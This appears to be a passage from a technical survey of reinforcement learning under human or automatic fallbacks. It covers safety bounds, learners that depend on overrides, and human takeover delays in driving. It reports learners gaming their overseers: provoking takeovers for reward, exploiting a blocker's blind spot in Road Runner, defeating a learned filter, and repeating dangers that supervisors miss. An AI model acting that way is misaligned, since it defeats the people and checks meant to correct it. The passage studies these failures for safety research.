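*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) adds a guarantee for when something goes wrong. The agent immediately yields to the fallback when an event with a sufficiently simple description first occurs, and the fallback may shut it down. This helps only if the event leaves time to prevent worse ones. The agent also isn't computable, and the paper warns that it might build a successor without the same restriction, which the fallback might be unable to stop. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites Cohen and Hutter and a newer technique by Ebtekar and Cohen, both of which rely on the uncertainty that even an ideal learner must retain about its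 environment.

### Learning who should drive

The theories above treat the fallback as a source of safe behaviour. The algorithm in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues, 2020) instead learns from experience where the human drives better and where the machine does. Both drivers' policies stay fixed, and the algorithm learns only the rule for switching between them. It minimises the sum of driving penalties, a penalty for each step of human control and a penalty for each switch.

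The algorithm estimates separately how each driver acts in each state and how the road responds to each action. Before every episode, it picks the switching rule that would perform best under the most favourable estimates consistent with the data. This optimism leads it to try combinations for which it has little data.

The comparison is with the best switching rule, which may do better than either driver alone. For episodes of H steps, S states, A actions and T steps in total, the main term of the regret bound is of order

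H × S × √(AT)

ignoring logarithms. The average regret per step therefore goes to zero. In their simulation, a car moves along a three-lane road for ten steps per episode, with three actions and about 1,900 states. Over 20,000 episodes, the bound comes to roughly 15 million. Hitting another car costs 10, the highest driving cost per step, so even a car that did so at every step would accumulate only 2 million. The bound starts to say something after about a million episodes.

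The algorithm learned much faster than that. The machine had trained on empty roads, while the simulated human judged obstacles imperfectly but coped better with traffic. In later episodes, the algorithm let the machine drive in light traffic and switched to the human in heavy traffic. Its regret levelled off, while the regret of either driver alone grew in proportion to the number of steps. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm did about as well for a single pair of drivers. With ten different humans, the new method was clearly better because it could pool what it learned about the road.

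An unreliable human does less harm here than in the other theories, because the algorithm measures the loss when the human drives and uses the machine where its loss is lower. The number of steps with human control need not shrink over time. If the human is better in heavy traffic and the penalty for human control is low, the human keeps taking control there indefinitely under the best rule.

However, the algorithm can only learn that the machine drives badly in heavy traffic by letting it drive there. A collision brings only a penalty of 10, because the next episode begins with an intact car. In the example with two doors and no reset, the algorithm could lose everything the first time it chooses a driver.

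The guarantee also assumes that people drive the same way however often the car hands over to them, which Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues acknowledge is often false. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) allows conditions to change over time when a system chooses among experts, and proves that the average regret still approaches zero if the system's predictions and information meet certain requirements. But its experts only make forecasts, so a bad choice of expert doesn't put the system in a worse state for the next step.

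## What is guaranteed after the fallback is removed

Most of the bounds so far describe the combined policy, so they no longer apply once the learner acts without the fallback.

### How a learner comes to depend on the fallback

Training under overrides leaves gaps in the learner's experience. Suppose a driving instructor corrects the steering whenever the car is half a metre off the centre of its lane. The pupil then never practises recovering from a full metre off. Once the pupil drives alone, small steering errors add up, and the car ends up in positions the pupil never trained for.

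The reward can also directly train the pupil to depend on takeovers. In the reference case, a pupil that could earn 0.9 per step alone gets a return of 100 instead of 90 if it provokes a takeover at every step. An algorithm that credits this reward to the pupil's proposals will reinforce the dangerous ones.

Even a perfect filter doesn't guarantee that the learner will be safe once the filter is removed. In Oh and colleagues' theorem, an unsafe proposal has the same value as the action the filter substitutes for it. If that substitute is the best action, a learner that always proposes the unsafe one is optimal under the filter but crashes without it.

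Peng and colleagues observed the extreme case when they trained EGPO without its limit on overrides. The fallback took over very often, and the learner came to drive straight toward the edge of the road. In tests without the fallback, it left the road in every run and never reached its destination, while the full method succeeded in 85 percent of runs. The learner's average return was 38, compared with 388 for the full method.

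How strongly a learner responds to overrides depends partly on its algorithm. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) works out what several algorithms converge to when their actions are changed before execution. An evolutionary search, which only compares the total rewards of whole policies, finds the policy that earns the most with the overrides in place. Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best without overrides, because it credits each reward to the executed action and values the next state as if the learner's own best action there will be executed.

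That does not guarantee a cure for dependence, because Q-learning's convergence requires the system to carry out every action in every state repeatedly, and an override rule prevents some of them. If the car never drives into the ditch, experience never corrects the network's estimate of the value of doing so. This may be why EGPO's learner collapsed, even though the update printed in the paper also values the next state by the learner's own actions.

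TS2C's update instead calculates the next state's value as if the combined policy will act there. The fallback's good driving then counts towards the value of any state in which it takes over. According to Langlois and Everitt's analysis, this kind of algorithm has an incentive to move towards such states.

### Penalties and caps

Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each override can discourage the learner from provoking overrides. If the learner earns 0.9 per step alone and the instructor earns 1, any penalty above 0.1 makes constantly provoking overrides worse than driving alone. Early in training, when the learner might earn only 0.2, the penalty has to exceed 0.8. Xue and colleagues use a penalty of 1 in TS2C. A car earns roughly 0.8 per step in MetaDrive, so a learner that handed over control on every step would get about −0.2 per step.

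A penalty for overrides discourages the pupil from depending on the instructor but doesn't rule it out. Suppose that once every 100 steps the car comes to a bend where the pupil would crash unless it slowed down, and that slowing down reduces its reward by 2. If the penalty is 1 per override, the pupil gets more reward by letting the instructor take the bend. The override rate is only 1 percent, but without the instructor the car crashes at the first bend.

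*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) uses a filter that plans ahead. When the filter replaces the learner's action with a safe one, the method subtracts a penalty from the reward based on the difference between the two actions, so an emergency stop leads to a larger penalty than a small steering correction. The study tested this in simulation and on a small real quadrotor.

EGPO sets a cap instead of a fixed price. The learner maximises its return subject to a limit C on the expected number of overridden steps per run. The algorithm turns this into an ordinary reward by subtracting

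λ × (overridden steps − C)

and adjusts the multiplier λ as training goes on. While overrides exceed the cap, λ rises, and when they drop below it, λ falls. A simple version of this adjustment tends to overshoot, because λ keeps rising until the excess is gone and is by then too high. Peng and colleagues therefore make λ respond to the current excess and its trend as well as to the accumulated excess. Without this refinement training was unstable, and the success rate was 67 percent.

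In another experiment, the learner received no driving reward, so its only goal was to avoid overrides. It still reached its destination in 79 percent of test runs. Overrides evidently contain much of the information needed to drive, at least when the fallback is a good driver.

Like a penalty, a cap has the weakness of treating all overrides alike. When Xue and colleagues ran EGPO for comparison, they set the cap, C, to 20, which is two seconds of driving. A learner could meet that cap and still need rescuing from a fatal crash once in every run. The full EGPO learner did far better, though it still collided more often alone than with the fallback during training.

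### Ending the run at the first override

SAILR keeps the learner from benefiting when the fallback rescues it. Wagener and colleagues train the learner on a surrogate problem that is identical to the real one until the learner proposes an action that the rule blocks. The surrogate run then ends with a reward of −1. In the real world, the fallback takes over and brings the system to safety, but the learner receives none of the reward from those steps.

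This design leads to a theorem about the learner alone. It assumes rewards between 0 and 1, and no reward after a failure. For any policy π acting alone, let P(π) be the discounted probability that it ever proposes an action the rule would block. If it first does so at step T, the real return and the surrogate return are the same up to that point. From then on, the real run earns something between 0 and 1/(1−γ), while the surrogate run gets −1 and nothing more. Writing J_s for the surrogate return, we have

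P(π) ≤ J(π) − J_s(π) ≤ (1 + 1/(1−γ)) × P(π)

Now take any comparison policy π*, and suppose training has brought the learner to within ε of the best possible surrogate return. At γ = 0.99 the factor on the right is 101, so

J(π*) ≤ J_s(π*) + 101 P(π*) ≤ J_s(π_l) + ε + 101 P(π*) ≤ J(π_l) + ε + 101 P(π*)

The first step uses the upper limit above. The second holds because no policy, π* included, can beat the learner by more than ε on the surrogate problem. The third holds because the surrogate return never exceeds the real one. Wagener and colleagues round the factor up to 2/(1−γ), which gives the bound in their Theorem 1:

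J(π*) − J(π_l) ≤ 2P(π*)/(1−γ) + ε

If the rule would have overridden the comparison policy with probability 0.01, the learner may lose up to 2 out of 100, plus ε. The unrounded factor gives 1.01 instead of 2, so the stated bound is almost twice as large as the proof requires.

The comparison policy can also be the fallback itself. If the fallback always makes the same choice in a given state, that choice is exactly as risky as the fallback, so the rule never blocks it. P is then zero, and the theorem gives a lower bound on the learner's return when it acts alone: J(π_l) ≥ J(π_f) − ε.

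For safety, consider the two ways in which the learner can fail without the fallback. It may fail without ever proposing a blocked action. Every such run is at least as likely under the combined policy, which carries out each permitted action at least as often as the learner proposes it. Or it may propose a blocked action first, which happens with discounted probability P(π_l). Therefore

risk of the learner alone ≤ risk of the combined policy + P(π_l)

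It remains to show that P(π_l) is at most ε. Change the learner so that whenever it would have proposed a blocked action, it picks a permitted one in the same state. The changed policy keeps all the reward the learner was getting, loses nothing afterwards because rewards are never negative, and avoids every penalty of 1. Its surrogate return is therefore higher by at least P(π_l). Since no policy can be more than ε better than the learner, P(π_l) ≤ ε. With the earlier bound on the combined policy, the learner's failure probability is at most

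F(start) + (σ + τ)/(1−γ) + ε

For a fallback with a starting risk of 0.1 percent, σ + τ = 0.0001 and ε = 0.01, this comes to 2.1 percent.

The same ε appears in both bounds, but a given value matters far more in the safety bound. Returns run up to 100, so an ε of 1 is a shortfall of 1 percent, which would be an excellent result for most learning algorithms. The safety bound adds ε to a probability, so an ε of 1 makes it vacuous. Keeping the addition to one percentage point requires the learner to be within 0.01 of the best surrogate return, which nobody can check because the best surrogate return is unknown.

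This bound assumes the worst case, in which the learner has no reward left to earn and a blocked proposal lowers its return only by the penalty of 1. Usually the learner also loses the reward it would have earned in the rest of the run. If it could still earn 100 from every state without an override, each blocked proposal would lower its return by 101, and an ε of 1 would add only about one percentage point.

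A larger penalty strengthens the safety bound too. The added risk is ε divided by the size of the penalty, and the allowance on return is (penalty + 1/(1−γ)) × P(π*). With a penalty of 100, an ε of 1 adds one percentage point of risk, and the allowance on return is 200 P(π*), the same as in the printed theorem. But large penalties make estimates of the return noisy during training, which may increase ε.

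Wagener and colleagues used a penalty of 2 for the point robot and 0.1 for the half-cheetah in their experiments. Larger penalties for the half-cheetah made the learner safer without the fallback but reduced its return, which is consistent with the two bounds.

### States with no permitted action

The proof moves each blocked proposal to a permitted action in the same state, so every state needs at least one permitted action. SAILR's comparison with the fallback guarantees one whenever τ is zero or more, because the action with the lowest estimated risk can't be riskier than the fallback's average. A fixed cap on risk doesn't guarantee one. On the icy bend, where even coasting has a crash probability of 0.1, a cap of 0.01 would block every action.

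Wagener and colleagues use a small example to show what goes wrong. A car can stay off a road and earn 0, or enter it and earn 1, but the road ends at a cliff and the car can't turn round. The rule blocks the only action available at the end. On the surrogate problem, entering the road is worth 1 − 0.99 × 1 = 0.01, slightly more than staying off it, so the best learner enters. During training an outside mechanism ends the run at the edge, but after training that mechanism is gone and the car goes over the cliff every time.

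A penalty above 1.01 would keep the learner off this road. But if the cliff is 500 steps away, discounting shrinks the penalty so much that it has to exceed 152. Longer roads require even larger penalties, so no fixed penalty works for every problem.

This probably explains why, on the half-cheetah, the learner had no violations while training with the rule that looked only one step ahead, but was consistently unsafe once the experimenters removed the rule. A robot that is already falling may have no action that keeps its next height within range. The learner could therefore run fast, start to fall, and incur a small penalty when the run ended.

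The rules that planned 16 steps ahead intervened while the robot could still recover, and the learners trained with them were consistently safe after the fallback was removed. Any penalty above zero was enough for these rules, but the one-step rule needed a relatively large one.

The same problem can arise when the fallback has equipment that the learner doesn't. If the fallback's emergency brake is twice as strong as the learner's brake, in some states only the fallback can stop in time. Wagener and colleagues' theorem requires that wherever the rule would override the learner, one of the learner's own actions would pass the test.

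### How much the overrides were worth

Xue and colleagues bound the difference between learner and combined policy for any override rule that switches by state, whatever the learner's training. Their Theorem 3.2 concerns the gap in experience. Let d_c and d_l be the shares of time, with later steps weighted less, that the combined policy and the learner alone spend in each state. Then

total difference between d_c and d_l ≤ γ/(1−γ) × w × D

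where D is the average distance between the fallback's and the learner's action probabilities in the states the combined policy visits, and w is again the share of overrides weighted by that distance. Theorem A.4 gives the corresponding gap in return:

|J(π_c) − J(π_l)| ≤ R_max/(1−γ)² × w × D

The weighted share is correct here, unlike in the paper's return floors. The product wD equals the plain share of overridden steps, u, times the average distance on those steps. Both bounds therefore tighten in direct proportion as overrides become rarer, because the combined policy and the learner behave identically wherever the fallback doesn't act.

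However, these limits can be too loose to be useful even when overrides are rare. The distance is at most 2, and with continuous controls it will often be close to that. If it is 2 and γ = 0.99, the limit on the difference in states is 198u. Two sets of shares can't differ by more than 2, so this limit is vacuous once u exceeds about 1 percent. The limit on the difference in return is 20,000 u R_max, which is vacuous once u exceeds 0.5 percent. TS2C's thresholds keep the override rate below 5 percent, and at 5 percent the limit on the difference in return is ten times the largest possible return.

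The exact gap is the sum of the gains in Zhang and colleagues' theorem, with later overrides discounted. The override rate determines the number of terms in this sum but not their size.

If a rule blocks exactly the actions that take the learner into a ditch on one step in a thousand, the combined policy returns 100 with an override rate of 0.1 percent. There are on average 0.1 discounted overrides, and each gains about 91, the return the learner can still expect once it is past the danger. Removing the fallback therefore lowers the return by 9.1, to the learner's own 90.9. Theorem A.4 limits this loss to 20. If the overrides had only prevented late braking that lowered the return by 0.5 each time, removing the fallback would have lowered it by 0.05 at the same override rate.

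Theorem A.4 and TS2C's lower bound on return together give a lower bound for the learner alone. In the reference case with τ = 0.1, the combined policy's return is at least 90. If rewards can reach 2 and the fallback overrides one step in 10,000, the learner's return without the fallback is at most 4 lower, so it is at least 86.

### Removing the fallback or keeping it

Sometimes the fallback has to be removed. A human instructor can't ride in every car, and Wagener and colleagues point out that a fallback may need computing power that is available only during training. Their planning fallback for the half-cheetah ran on 64-core servers, and each training run took 24 hours.

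The first half of SAILR's safety proof gives designers a test to run before they remove a fallback. When the learner acts alone, its risk exceeds that of the combined policy by at most the probability that a run contains an override. This holds for any override rule and any training method. Designers can measure that probability while the fallback is still in place. If a fixed learner completes 3,000 runs without an override, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one run in a thousand would contain an override. Removing the fallback then adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk under the same conditions. A learner that is still overridden on 1 percent of its steps would almost certainly fail this test.

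There is a strong case for keeping the fallback where possible, since Yun and colleagues' quadrotor had unsafe runs without its filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots for competitive games, uses the same filter during and after training. The learner experiences the effects of each override during training, so it learns tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides.

A permanent fallback changes what the learner should be trained to do. If overrides are harmless and the fallback drives well, penalizing the learner for them only makes it more timid. But a learner that adapts to a filter may also find the filter's mistakes. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which the learner eventually produced inputs that defeated a learned filter.

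Training a policy not to depend on its fallback can be worthwhile even when the fallback stays. *CBF-RL* (2025) compares robot policies trained with a filter alone and with a filter plus a safety term in the reward. The policy trained with the filter alone did well while the filter was active but much worse without it. The policy trained with both could still reach its goal after the filter was removed.

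Suppose the combined policy fails in 0.1 percent of runs, and a fault disables the fallback in 1 percent of runs. If the learner alone fails in 2 percent of runs, the overall failure rate is about 0.12 percent. If the learner always fails without the fallback, the overall rate is about 1.1 percent, and nearly all the failures happen when the fallback is disabled.

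## When the fallback is a human who errs, misses dangers or reacts late

A fallback that stays in place is often a person. In EGPO's theorem, the fallback's only weakness is its error rate e, because a formula determines when it takes over. A human supervisor can also miss the danger or notice it too late to act.

### Wrong actions and missed dangers

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, replace EGPO's trained fallback with a person at a steering wheel. In their method, HACO, the person watches the learner drive and takes over whenever it seems necessary. Their theorem therefore needs the miss rate m as well as e. It limits the expected discounted count of unsafe actions:

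count ≤ (e + m + γe²K/(1−γ)) / (1−γ)

K is again the size of the largest permitted set of actions, at most 4 for steering and pedals. With γ = 0.99, error and miss rates of 0.001 give a bound of 0.2 plus at most 0.04. Rates of 0.01 give a bound between 2 and 6, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

The proof does not support the e² in this formula. It follows EGPO's proof, with m in place of e/c, and arrives at γeK/(1−γ), but the last line squares e without justification. If e is not squared, rates of 0.001 give a limit of up to 39.8 instead of 0.24.

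The printed limit is true all the same, because the direct count of failures that works for EGPO works here too. The chance that the person lets an unsafe action through or takes one is at most e + m per step, so

count ≤ (e + m)/(1−γ)

This gives 0.2 and 2 for the two cases. Multiplying the probabilities that each step is safe, instead of adding the probabilities that each is unsafe, gives a bound that never exceeds 1. For a run that lasts 100 steps on average, the probability of at least one unsafe action is at most 17 percent with rates of 0.001 and 67 percent with rates of 0.01.

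All this requires m to be a probability. Li and colleagues describe it as one, but their formula measures the area of the unsafe actions that the person would let through, which leaves the same gap for continuous actions as in EGPO's proof. Defining m as the chance that the person fails to stop an unsafe action the learner has proposed closes this gap. If the learner proposes unsafe actions on a share q of steps, the risk per step is then at most e + qm. A supervisor who misses one unsafe action in a hundred adds 0.01 to this bound if the learner always proposes unsafe actions, but 0.0002 if it does so on 2 percent of steps.

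### Human supervision in experiments

Li and colleagues tested HACO in MetaDrive, with one person supervising each training run. Training took 50 minutes, or 30,000 steps, and the person drove for 28 percent of the steps. The car had an average of 30 collisions per training run, over three runs. Afterwards the learner, driving alone on new roads, reached its destination in 83 percent of drives, with 0.79 collisions per drive.

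Soft actor-critic with a collision penalty did about as well in the test, but it had 2,768 collisions during training, 92 times as many. Most of this difference comes from the length of training, since soft actor-critic took a million steps. Per step, HACO's collision rate was only 2.8 times lower, 0.0010 compared with 0.0028. (This comparison is a little unfair to HACO, because the million steps include a long period in which the other learner already drove well.)

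Peng and colleagues earlier ran a small trial of EGPO with a human fallback. One staff member supervised training on a single map for 15,000 steps, with a total cost of 6.14, or 0.0004 per step. The learner then succeeded in 90 percent of test runs, compared with 95 percent for the person. Soft actor-critic with a cost limit reached 94 percent but took 185,000 steps and incurred a cost of 452.5.

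As a rough guess, missing dangers or noticing them too late matters more than driving errors. HACO's supervisor, driving alone, had 0.16 collisions per run. If a run takes about 500 steps, as human drives did in the C-HAC study, that is about 0.0003 per step, and the supervisor's own driving would account for about three of the 30 collisions. The other 27 would come from dangers that the supervisor missed or noticed too late. The true split may be more even, because rescuing a car is harder than ordinary driving.

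These rates are too high for a strong guarantee. To keep the expected discounted count at 0.01, e + m must be at most 0.0001, which is one unsafe step per 17 minutes of driving. HACO's car had a collision every 100 seconds, though MetaDrive counts collisions with traffic cones as well as cars, and people may be less careful in a simulator. To keep the risk over an hour to 1 percent, the rate has to be below 0.0000003 per step. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 300 hours of supervised driving without a failure.

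In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) calculated how long a person must supervise a learner before software can take over the supervision. In their experiments, a person watched a learner play slowed-down Atari games for about four hours and blocked every action that was about to cause a catastrophe, such as losing a life. A neural network, the blocker, learned to imitate these decisions and then permanently replaced the person.

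In two games, Pong and Space Invaders, the learner caused no catastrophes. In the third, Road Runner, supervision reduced the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, which still means a thousand deaths in ten million frames. An earlier version of the blocker had failed after 16 million frames. The learner learned to score more by waiting in the top right corner of the screen until its pursuer killed it, and the blocker did not detect the danger. The supervisors then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in their own 20,000 decisions and retrained the blocker, which made deaths 20 times rarer.

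In Pong, the person needed 0.8 seconds per frame, and the blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophic actions. At first the learner attempted one every 166 frames, so collecting the examples took 4.4 hours. Once it had learned to avoid them, it attempted one about every 100,000 frames. At that rate, the person would watch for about 22 hours between attempts, and collecting 120 examples would take 110 days.

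Reaction time hardly mattered in these experiments because the games ran slowly and Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose catastrophes that a last-moment action could prevent.

### When the override comes late

The car in the earlier braking example needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s. A driver who takes two seconds to react covers another 40 m first, so the alarm has to sound at least 80 m before the obstacle. This assumes the learner holds its speed during those two seconds. If it instead accelerates at 3 m/s², the car covers 46 m, reaches 26 m/s and then needs 68 m to stop, for a total of 114 m.

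The idea of a recoverable set extends to the general case, in which the human takes control D steps after an alarm. Let R_D contain every state from which, whatever the learner does, the system stays safe for D more steps and is then in the human's recoverable set. The alarm must sound as soon as the learner proposes an action that could take the system out of R_D.

The proof is again by induction. If the system starts in R_D and no alarm sounds, the next state is also in R_D. If an alarm sounds, the current state is still in R_D, so the system remains safe during the delay and the human takes over in a recoverable state. With D = 0, this is the ordinary rule for recoverable sets.

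R_D may be empty when the delay is long. At 20 m/s, a moderate turn of the wheel that accelerates a car sideways at 3 m/s² moves it 6 m sideways in two seconds, which is more than the width of a lane. If the learner can steer freely during the delay, no position in the lane belongs to R_D. A driver with a two-second delay then can't guarantee that the car stays in its lane, however early the alarm sounds. Something faster than the driver has to limit the steering during the delay.

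Reaction times also vary, so D has no single value. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews measurements of how long people take to take over. Across 520 cases in the research literature, the average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Across 1,143 cases from four car manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds.

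*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, links longer take-over times to holding a phone or looking at something other than the road. Drivers took over faster in urgent situations, after practice, and when the car alerted them by sound or vibration. Where the average time was longer, times also varied more, so the slowest reactions are much slower when drivers are distracted.

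For a guarantee, the slow reactions matter more than the average, because a reaction that comes too late counts as a missed danger. Suppose that times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow reactions, with an average of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of half that. For a car at 20 m/s that needs 40 m to stop:

| Time to react before braking must start | Distance at the alarm | Share of drivers who react too late |
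|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 50 m | 99.96% |
| 2.72 s | 94 m | 41% |
| 7 s | 180 m | 1.3% |
| 10.5 s | 250 m | 0.1% |

An alarm timed for the average driver would thus fail two times in five. The standard deviation is an assumption, but any distribution with a long tail leads to a similar conclusion.

Some production cars give far less warning than this. In the road tests of *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, one car signalled the driver to take over an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and another did so an average of 0.47 seconds before.

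Drivers who react quickly do not necessarily react well. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning, but most safely with seven. Another study it cites found that drivers understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds' warning. A driver who grabs the wheel after one second without knowing what is wrong may have a high e despite a low D.

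### What constant error rates leave out

The theorem needs e and m to hold in every state, and in some states people nearly always fail. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a test in which 32 people drove a simulated car that steered itself until it reached the limit of its abilities in a bend. None kept the car out of the oncoming lane, which gives 95 percent confidence that the failure rate in that situation is above 91 percent. With m that high, the limit on the count is above 91 out of a possible 100, even if the same drivers make no mistakes anywhere else.

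The theorem's states describe the road, but a person's chance of missing a danger also depends on their attention. For example, a danger might take two seconds, or 20 steps, to become a crash. A driver who misses it with probability 0.1 at each step, independently, has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing it at all 20 steps. A driver who spends a tenth of the time looking at a phone, for ten seconds at a stretch, has the same average miss rate per step but about an 8 percent chance of missing the danger at all 20 steps.

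The human and the learner may also fail in the same situations. Suppose 2 percent of driving takes place in fog, where the learner proposes an unsafe action on half of all steps and the person misses half of the dangers. In clear weather, neither ever fails. The fraction of unsafe steps is then 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005. This is fifty times the 0.0001 obtained by multiplying the learner's error rate by the person's miss rate, each of which is 1 percent when averaged over all driving conditions. The bound should therefore use, as m, the person's miss rate on the errors this particular learner makes, which here is 50 percent.

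Training can raise that rate, because a penalty for overrides punishes only the dangerous actions that the supervisor notices. If driving very close to parked cars saves time and the supervisor never objects, training reinforces the behavior. The learner in Road Runner found its corner of the screen in much the same way.

People also watch less closely when a system seems to work well. Suppose the learner improves until it is dangerous on 0.1 percent of steps instead of 1 percent, but the supervisor, now trusting it more, misses 10 percent of dangers instead of 1 percent. The risk of a missed danger per step was 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 and is now 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, so the supervisor's extra misses cancel the learner's improvement.

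Surveys suggest that drivers respond much more to doubts about the car than to doubts about their own alertness. In *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation*, 76 percent of respondents said they switch the system off when they don't trust it. Only 22 percent did so when they noticed they were getting sleepy, and 26 percent when they were bored. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* describes a 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber vehicle killed a pedestrian while the backup driver was watching television on a phone.

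### Learning from late overrides

A late override also gives the learner misleading information. Suppose the learner drifts towards the verge and then steers back, and the supervisor grabs the wheel half a second later. A fixed penalty for the override then falls on the correction instead of the drift. When Li and colleagues tried a fixed penalty in HACO, the learner stopped moving. HACO's usual penalty depends on the angle between the learner's action and the person's, so a learner that is already making the right correction when the person takes over receives almost no penalty.

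Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, trained a simulated humanoid robot on equal amounts of data from overrides with low, average and high delay. Its reward was 4,165, 3,714 and 3,343 respectively, and falls and other early endings were three times as common with high delay as with low. If the supervisor intervenes only just before a crash, the learner sees how to avoid the crash but not how to avoid the situation that led to it.

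In their method, the supervisor rates afterwards how late each override was, from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent the crash). The method then compares stretches of driving. A stretch that led to an override must have been worse than one that didn't, if the supervisor was at least as tolerant during the first as during the second. A network learns from many such comparisons how bad each action is, and the learner trains to avoid bad actions even where the supervisor never intervened.

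On a simulated motorway, 34 percent of this learner's runs ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 85 percent for a learner that only imitated the supervisor's corrections. With less accurate labels for the delay, this learner's rate was 58 percent. The gap was much smaller at an intersection, with 40 percent for this learner and 45 percent for the imitator. The method helps the learner learn more from late overrides, but it doesn't prevent crashes that happen because an override came too late.

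Other recent methods try to make imperfect human signals less harmful. *GAINS* (2026) accounts for tired or slow supervisors who intervene at different times in similar situations. It learns the distribution of possible returns for each action, instead of only the average, and explores cautiously where that distribution includes bad outcomes. *OHP-RL* (2026) uses the person's corrections to guide the learner's updates without treating them as demonstrations to copy, so the learner need not imitate clumsy corrections.

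### Letting software call the human

A person who doesn't have to watch all the time may be less tired when needed. In *Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* (AGSA), a third policy, the gate, decides at each step whether the learner or the human should drive. Xue, An and Yan, in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, designed it for people who may drive badly and react late but can still judge afterwards what went well. (Xue also led the work on TS2C.)

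Whenever the gate hands control to the person, they drive for a few steps and then say whether the handover was justified and whether this stretch of human driving was better than the previous one. A network uses the second judgement to estimate a reward for every state and action, and the gate learns to maximise the long-run total of this reward and the signal from the first judgement. The learner gets a reward of −1 for the step before each handover and 0 otherwise, and it doesn't copy the human.

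Many learners that consult a mentor ask for help when a situation is unfamiliar, but familiar situations can also be dangerous. In an example from Xue and colleagues, a car was pointing in a dangerous direction, but a gate based on uncertainty was unlikely to call for help. After a few visits to such a state, the system is familiar with it, even if it is still dangerous.

Their first theorem gives a return floor relative to the better of the two drivers:

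J(π_c) ≥ max(J(human), J(learner)) − 2ε_r/(1−γ)²

where ε_r is the largest error in the estimated reward for any state and action. In the reference case the allowance is 20,000ε_r, so keeping it to 10 requires an error of at most 0.0005, when the fallback earns 1 per step.

A shorter argument gives a floor that is a hundred times tighter. An error of ε_r per step changes the return of any policy by at most ε_r/(1−γ). The gate could always choose the human or always choose the learner, so the best gate under the estimated reward does at least as well as either of them under that reward. Switching to the true reward changes the gate's return by at most ε_r/(1−γ), and the same limit applies to the human's and the learner's returns. The gate's true return can therefore fall below the better of theirs by at most 2ε_r/(1−γ), or 200ε_r. An error of 0.05 is then small enough.

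Either version assumes that the gate can always leave the human in control. But in the printed algorithm, the human drives for four steps per call, and the learner must then drive for at least one. If the learner would swerve into a barrier on that step, the combined policy can be far worse than the human alone. The theorem also omits the person's verdict on each call, which is part of the real gate's reward. Comparisons between stretches of driving don't determine the scale of the reward, so ε_r can be large even if every comparison is correct.

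A second theorem bounds the learner's return after training. The best learner under the −1 penalties has a return of at least the human's minus 4ε_r/(1−γ)². The proof assumes that a learner can avoid every call, which may be impossible on a difficult road. It is also missing some minus signs, so its last lines, as written, imply that the learner outperforms the human by more when the reward estimate is worse.

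For safety, Xue and colleagues replace reward with cost and conclude that the combined policy's cost is at most that of the safer driver plus a similar allowance. This bound holds for a gate based only on cost, but it may not hold for one that trades off crashes against speed, as people's preferences presumably do.

AGSA was tested in MetaDrive on students with little or no experience of the simulator, with random delays added to the controls. Over 20,000 steps, its safety cost was 51, compared with 63 and 64 for two methods in which the person watched throughout. AGSA needed human involvement on only 40 percent of steps. When its learner later drove alone, it reached the destination in 40 percent of runs, compared with 19 and 17 percent for the other two. Participants rated the concentration AGSA required at 1.6 out of 5, compared with at least 4.5 for the other two.

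A cost of 51 in 20,000 steps is 0.0026 per step, more than twice HACO's rate and about 25 times the rate required for a discounted count of 0.01. The comparison with HACO isn't exact, since these participants were less experienced and the cost here includes leaving the road. But delay is an inherent problem for a gate, because a person who has stopped watching takes longer to take over. The gate therefore has to predict danger several seconds earlier than a supervisor with both hands near the wheel would need to notice it, and nobody is watching if it fails to call.

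### An automatic fallback behind the human

The most direct remedy for a slow or absent human is a second fallback that doesn't need a human. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* describes such a system for a self-driving car that may warn its driver to take over. The system compares the time left before the car gets too close to a hazard with the time the driver needs to react, take the controls and steady the car. If the driver has too little time, the car starts to brake or steer clear by itself while the warning continues.

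In the braking example, the car could alert the driver 250 m before the obstacle and brake by itself at 40 m if the driver has not reacted. The guarantee then depends on the automatic brake's recoverable set and not on the human delay D. The car could also brake gently, at 2 m/s², while the driver takes two seconds to react. It would cover 36 m and slow to 16 m/s, and the driver would then need only 26 m to stop, so the alarm could sound 62 m before the obstacle instead of 80 m.

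The simulated car in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* allowed people to sleep. It gave them 30 seconds to take over and then came to a standstill. That works if the automation can still drive safely for those 30 seconds and it is then safe to stop. Stopping on a motorway in fog may be more dangerous than continuing to drive.

Multiplying two fallbacks' failure rates gives the rate at which both fail only if the failures are independent. If the driver misses 10 percent of dangers and the automatic brake independently fails to act on 1 percent, one danger in a thousand gets past both. If fog blinds the driver and the brake's camera together, as many as one in a hundred could get past.

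*UniIntervene++* (2026) reverses the order of the two fallbacks. A trained agent decides when and how to correct a robot and when to hand back control, while a human can still take over as a last resort. This spares the human routine corrections but requires them to stay alert for rare events, which is the task supervisors seem to do worst.

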